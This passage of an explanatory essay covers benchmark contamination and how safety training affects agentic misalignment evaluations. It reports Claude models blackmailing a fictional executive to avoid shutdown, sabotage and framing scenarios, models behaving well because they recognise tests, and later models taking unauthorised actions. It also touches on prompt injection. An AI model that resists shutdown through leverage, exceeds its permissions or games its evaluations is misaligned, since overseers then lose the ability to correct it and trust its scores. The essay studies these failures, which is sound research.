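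This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the material. They may have learned it from the benchmark or from its public source projects, but either way they had an advantage on the test. OpenAI also reports evidence that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, but it doesn't estimate how many points this added to any model's score or give results on new tasks of equal difficulty. The faulty tests and the exposure together make a convincing case for dropping the benchmark.

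OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which its questioning had found fewer and milder signs of exposure. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew the recommendation. Scores on the 731 public tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

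Some of the broken tasks must be passable, because no model could score much above 70% if they were all impossible. Their tests may be too lenient, which was one of the faults OpenAI found. So a replacement benchmark isn't necessarily sounder. The designers of SWE-Bench Pro also set out to make its tasks longer and more realistic, so the low early scores on it weren't evidence that results on the old benchmark were inflated.

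### Problems that nobody had solved

The strongest evidence that models do more than repeat memorised answers comes from problems that had no known answer. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI published the proof and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

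No training set contained this proof, because it didn't yet exist. The models will have learned much of the relevant mathematics from people's work, as any mathematician does, but combining known methods into a new proof is a form of transfer that recalling a memorised answer can't explain. Memorisation therefore can't fully explain what current models can do. The small gaps on GSM1k and on the audited kiwi questions are weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

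None of this validates a particular benchmark score. A model can prove a new theorem and still have memorised half of a medical exam. A proof is also a single success, perhaps after many attempts and a lot of computation, whereas a benchmark measures how often a model is right across many questions. To find out whether a score of 90% on that exam reflects medical knowledge, a developer still has to test the model on new medical questions.

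The proof also doesn't show that training on question banks produced the ability. The models also went through pretraining and other kinds of training, and the result doesn't separate their effects. To separate them, researchers would have to train copies of the same model with and without the question bank, then test both on problems written afterwards. The OpenThoughts experiments came closer to this, since a small model did far better on recent competition problems after training on a large bank of worked solutions. That is much better evidence that a question bank can teach mathematics, even though the problems are far easier than the local smoothing conjecture.

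## Safety training on scenarios that resemble the evaluation

Developers also train models in how to behave. A better score on a test of behaviour, like a better exam score, may mean that the model has improved in general or only that it has practised the test. Anthropic faced this problem with its agentic misalignment evaluation, which tests whether a model will do something seriously harmful while working as an agent, using tools such as email without a person approving each step.

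In the best-known scenario, the model handles email for a fictional organisation and has a goal, such as serving American interests. It learns from the emails that the organisation is about to shut it down, and that Kyle, who will carry out the shutdown, is having an affair. The model can accept the shutdown or threaten to expose Kyle unless he cancels it. In other scenarios, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such tests honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave, and the score is the share of runs in which it does. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a short account of the company's attempts to fix the problem, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

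*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misbehavior to a gap in training. Nearly all the safety training Anthropic gave Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chat without tools. The researchers think that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. Some evidence for this is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in the research scenario when the AI character had a name other than Claude. The obvious remedy was to train the model on the kind of situation its safety training had lacked.

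### Near copies of the test

Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of new honeypots, each with a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. They collected responses to these, kept about 10,000 in which the model did not take the unethical option, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. Although the training scenarios were much like the test, the average misbehaviour rate on three honeypot evaluations fell only from 22% to 15%.

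The researchers then improved the responses by adding instructions to the prompt used to generate them, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training. The model still resisted in every example they kept, but it now wrote more about its ethical reasons for resisting. Training on these responses worked much better.

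The most efficient data set, "difficult advice", contained no honeypots. In its scenarios, Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or getting round oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants automated defences to act more often without staff approval. Claude declines to name a new threshold and instead suggests ways to speed up the approvals.

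| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Average misbehaviour on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, model resists | About 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, model resists and gives better reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | About 85 million | 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | About 1% |

The amount of data doesn't explain these differences. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results. The advice set was also the smallest by far, which should have put it at a disadvantage.

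Most of the advice data's effect came from having Claude rewrite each piece of advice with reference to the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Moving the dilemma from the AI to the user therefore achieved little by itself. The advice also had to be good. Similarly, in Han and colleagues' experiments, Llama learned more from practice questions when the answers included an explanation.

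The advice set was also closer to the evaluation than it looks. Its makers began by giving Claude a summary of the failure that worried them, which was a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. They then had Claude derive principles and scenarios from that summary. In question-bank terms, the evaluation tested a practised concept in a new item format, not a held-out concept.

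### What carried over to the audits

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit, a broader test in which one model typically invents scenarios and plays the people in them while another judges how the tested model behaves. Training on honeypots didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audit, even with the larger set. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. The gain from training on honeypots was therefore shallow and generalized less than the gain from training on advice.

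The reason is less clear, because the advice covered different situations from the honeypots and had also gone through the rewriting step, which the honeypot responses had not. Rewriting the honeypot responses in the same way and auditing the result would show whether the new situations mattered or only the better answers did.

The researchers also cite Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on honeypots like these. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. This is consistent with their account, but it is weak evidence on its own because Anthropic changed much else between the two models.

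Kutasov and colleagues provide cleaner evidence on the effect of variety. They took chat exercises in which users make harmful requests, left the requests unchanged, and added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions. Although the model never needed the tools, mixing in these altered exercises made its honeypot scores improve slightly but significantly faster during reinforcement learning.

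### Documents and stories

Another approach was to change what the model learned about AIs before chat training. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on generated documents, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts discussing Claude's constitution, and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many were about ordinary but difficult conversations. Training on a large mixture of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmless behaviour.

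The control for size is weaker here because the comparison model skipped the document stage, so it had less training as well as different training. Kutasov and colleagues found that blackmail rates fell as the document set grew, up to 350 million tokens, but they didn't compare these sets with equally large ones on another subject. They also say they don't know which features of the stories matter.

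OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) has a more informative control. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar in size to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing the right action, another on the same number of documents about AIs choosing the wrong action, and a third on neither set. They then gave all three the same reasoning training and no safety training.

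On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked as expected. On most of the chat tests, the models trained on good and bad examples had similar results, and on tests of agents none of the three models was significantly better on average. Blackmail was a partial exception, where the model that had read about well-behaved AIs did best, but the one that had read about badly behaved AIs also did better than the one that had read neither. Some of the benefit evidently came from reading about AI safety at all, and the same may be true of Anthropic's drop from 65% to 19%.

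These results don't refute Anthropic's. OpenAI used fictional scenarios built around a single choice, while Anthropic used many kinds of documents about a whole constitution and followed them with safety training. But OpenAI's results do show that training on 340 million tokens about good behaviour doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

### How training uses up a test

Kutasov and colleagues mainly object that training on near copies of the evaluation makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. To use invented figures, suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of honeypots and in 5% of some other situations that nobody has thought to test. Training on honeypots cuts the first rate to 1% but leaves the second at 5%. The developer now sees a reassuring score instead of a warning, although the model has changed little.

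This matters less if the test covers the whole problem. If the fault is a particular wording that bypasses a model's safeguards, the researchers think it sensible to train on that wording directly, but they regard blackmail as a symptom of something broader. The loss also matters less if the developer has other good tests. In this case, a separate audit revealed how little the honeypot training had achieved.

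A developer can overfit to a test without training on anything like it, by choosing whichever method scores best. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try many training methods on small open models. The agents could not train on test items, but they could see the scores. One group worked on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. When methods were selected by a single benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other.

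When the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks together, the gains carried over much better. For all ten faults that Chen and colleagues studied, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their data sets and checked the honeypot scores as they went, so those scores weren't fully independent of their choice of data. The better audit result is therefore stronger evidence for the advice data than the fall in honeypot scores to about 1%.

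Training on scenarios that resemble an evaluation also affects how to read the scores of released models. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on its agentic misalignment evaluation, which it published in 2025. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 on near copies of the evaluation. It did not do this with later models, but their pretraining data may include discussion of the evaluation. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models pretrained before the evaluation was published, so their findings concern Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are now well behind the best models.

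### Whether the audits are independent

Anthropic built both the audit and the training data. Its view of good conduct presumably shaped both, so a model might learn to sound the way the judge prefers, as some of the medical models seem to have done. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has sections on testing by outside groups such as the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, but the comparison between honeypots and advice comes from Anthropic's own audit.

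A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Its rate of misbehaviour on honeypots could fall because it has become better behaved or because it has become better at spotting honeypots, and training on thousands of them could plausibly teach it either. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on near copies of test scenarios, and the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* attributes the model's 0% score on Anthropic's misalignment tests to its having realised when it was in a test. OpenAI's researchers name the same problem as a limitation of their document experiments.

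Newer models may be better at recognising tests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 remarks on being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal states largely distinguish tests from real use, though so far with only modest effects on its behaviour. A model may also recognise a test without saying so, since newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Auditors can make scenarios more realistic, as Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tries to do. They can also suppress the internal signs of test recognition and see whether the model still behaves well, as Anthropic has done with the agentic misalignment evaluation.

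New scenarios provide another check, as new questions do for exams. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote such scenarios and found that later models from several companies, including Anthropic, still took unauthorised actions. They were searching for failures, so we can't infer from their rates how often this happens in ordinary use or whether the models have improved. But their results show that a perfect score on the old scenarios leaves many failures undetected.

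Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic overall. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement summarises experience and appears in a statement of research plans, so it carries less weight than an experiment. It is compatible with the advice results, since training on advice did better than training on near copies in one audit but may not have changed the model's behaviour everywhere. It is still a reason not to assume that a method that worked on Sonnet 4 has solved the problem for its successors.

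### Knowing the right answer and acting on it

Safety training closely resembles question-bank training in medicine or law in how the training material affects results. Near copies of a test can raise the score on that test and do little elsewhere, while good explanations and varied situations seem to help, as they did in several of the question-bank experiments.

The power-grid question has no answer key, unlike the screening question, where the chance that a patient with a positive result has the disease is 9.2% whoever marks the answer. Anthropic's constitution favours leaving the power-grid decision to the people responsible, but someone else might reasonably have wanted Claude to recommend a figure. A rise in the audit score therefore means that the model has moved closer to one developer's idea of good conduct, as a judge model interprets it.

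The other difference is that a model can know what it ought to do and not do it. In one of the blackmail runs that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the model wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", then argued that its goal came first. It would probably have passed a written question on whether blackmail is wrong. After training on the constitution, models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this gap remained even in Opus 4.5.

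Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which they take as a sign that the models had absorbed its content to some extent. But the models had trained on different amounts of constitutional text, and training on more of it could have improved recall and reduced blackmail independently. Comparing models trained on the same amount would better test whether knowing the constitution reduces blackmail.
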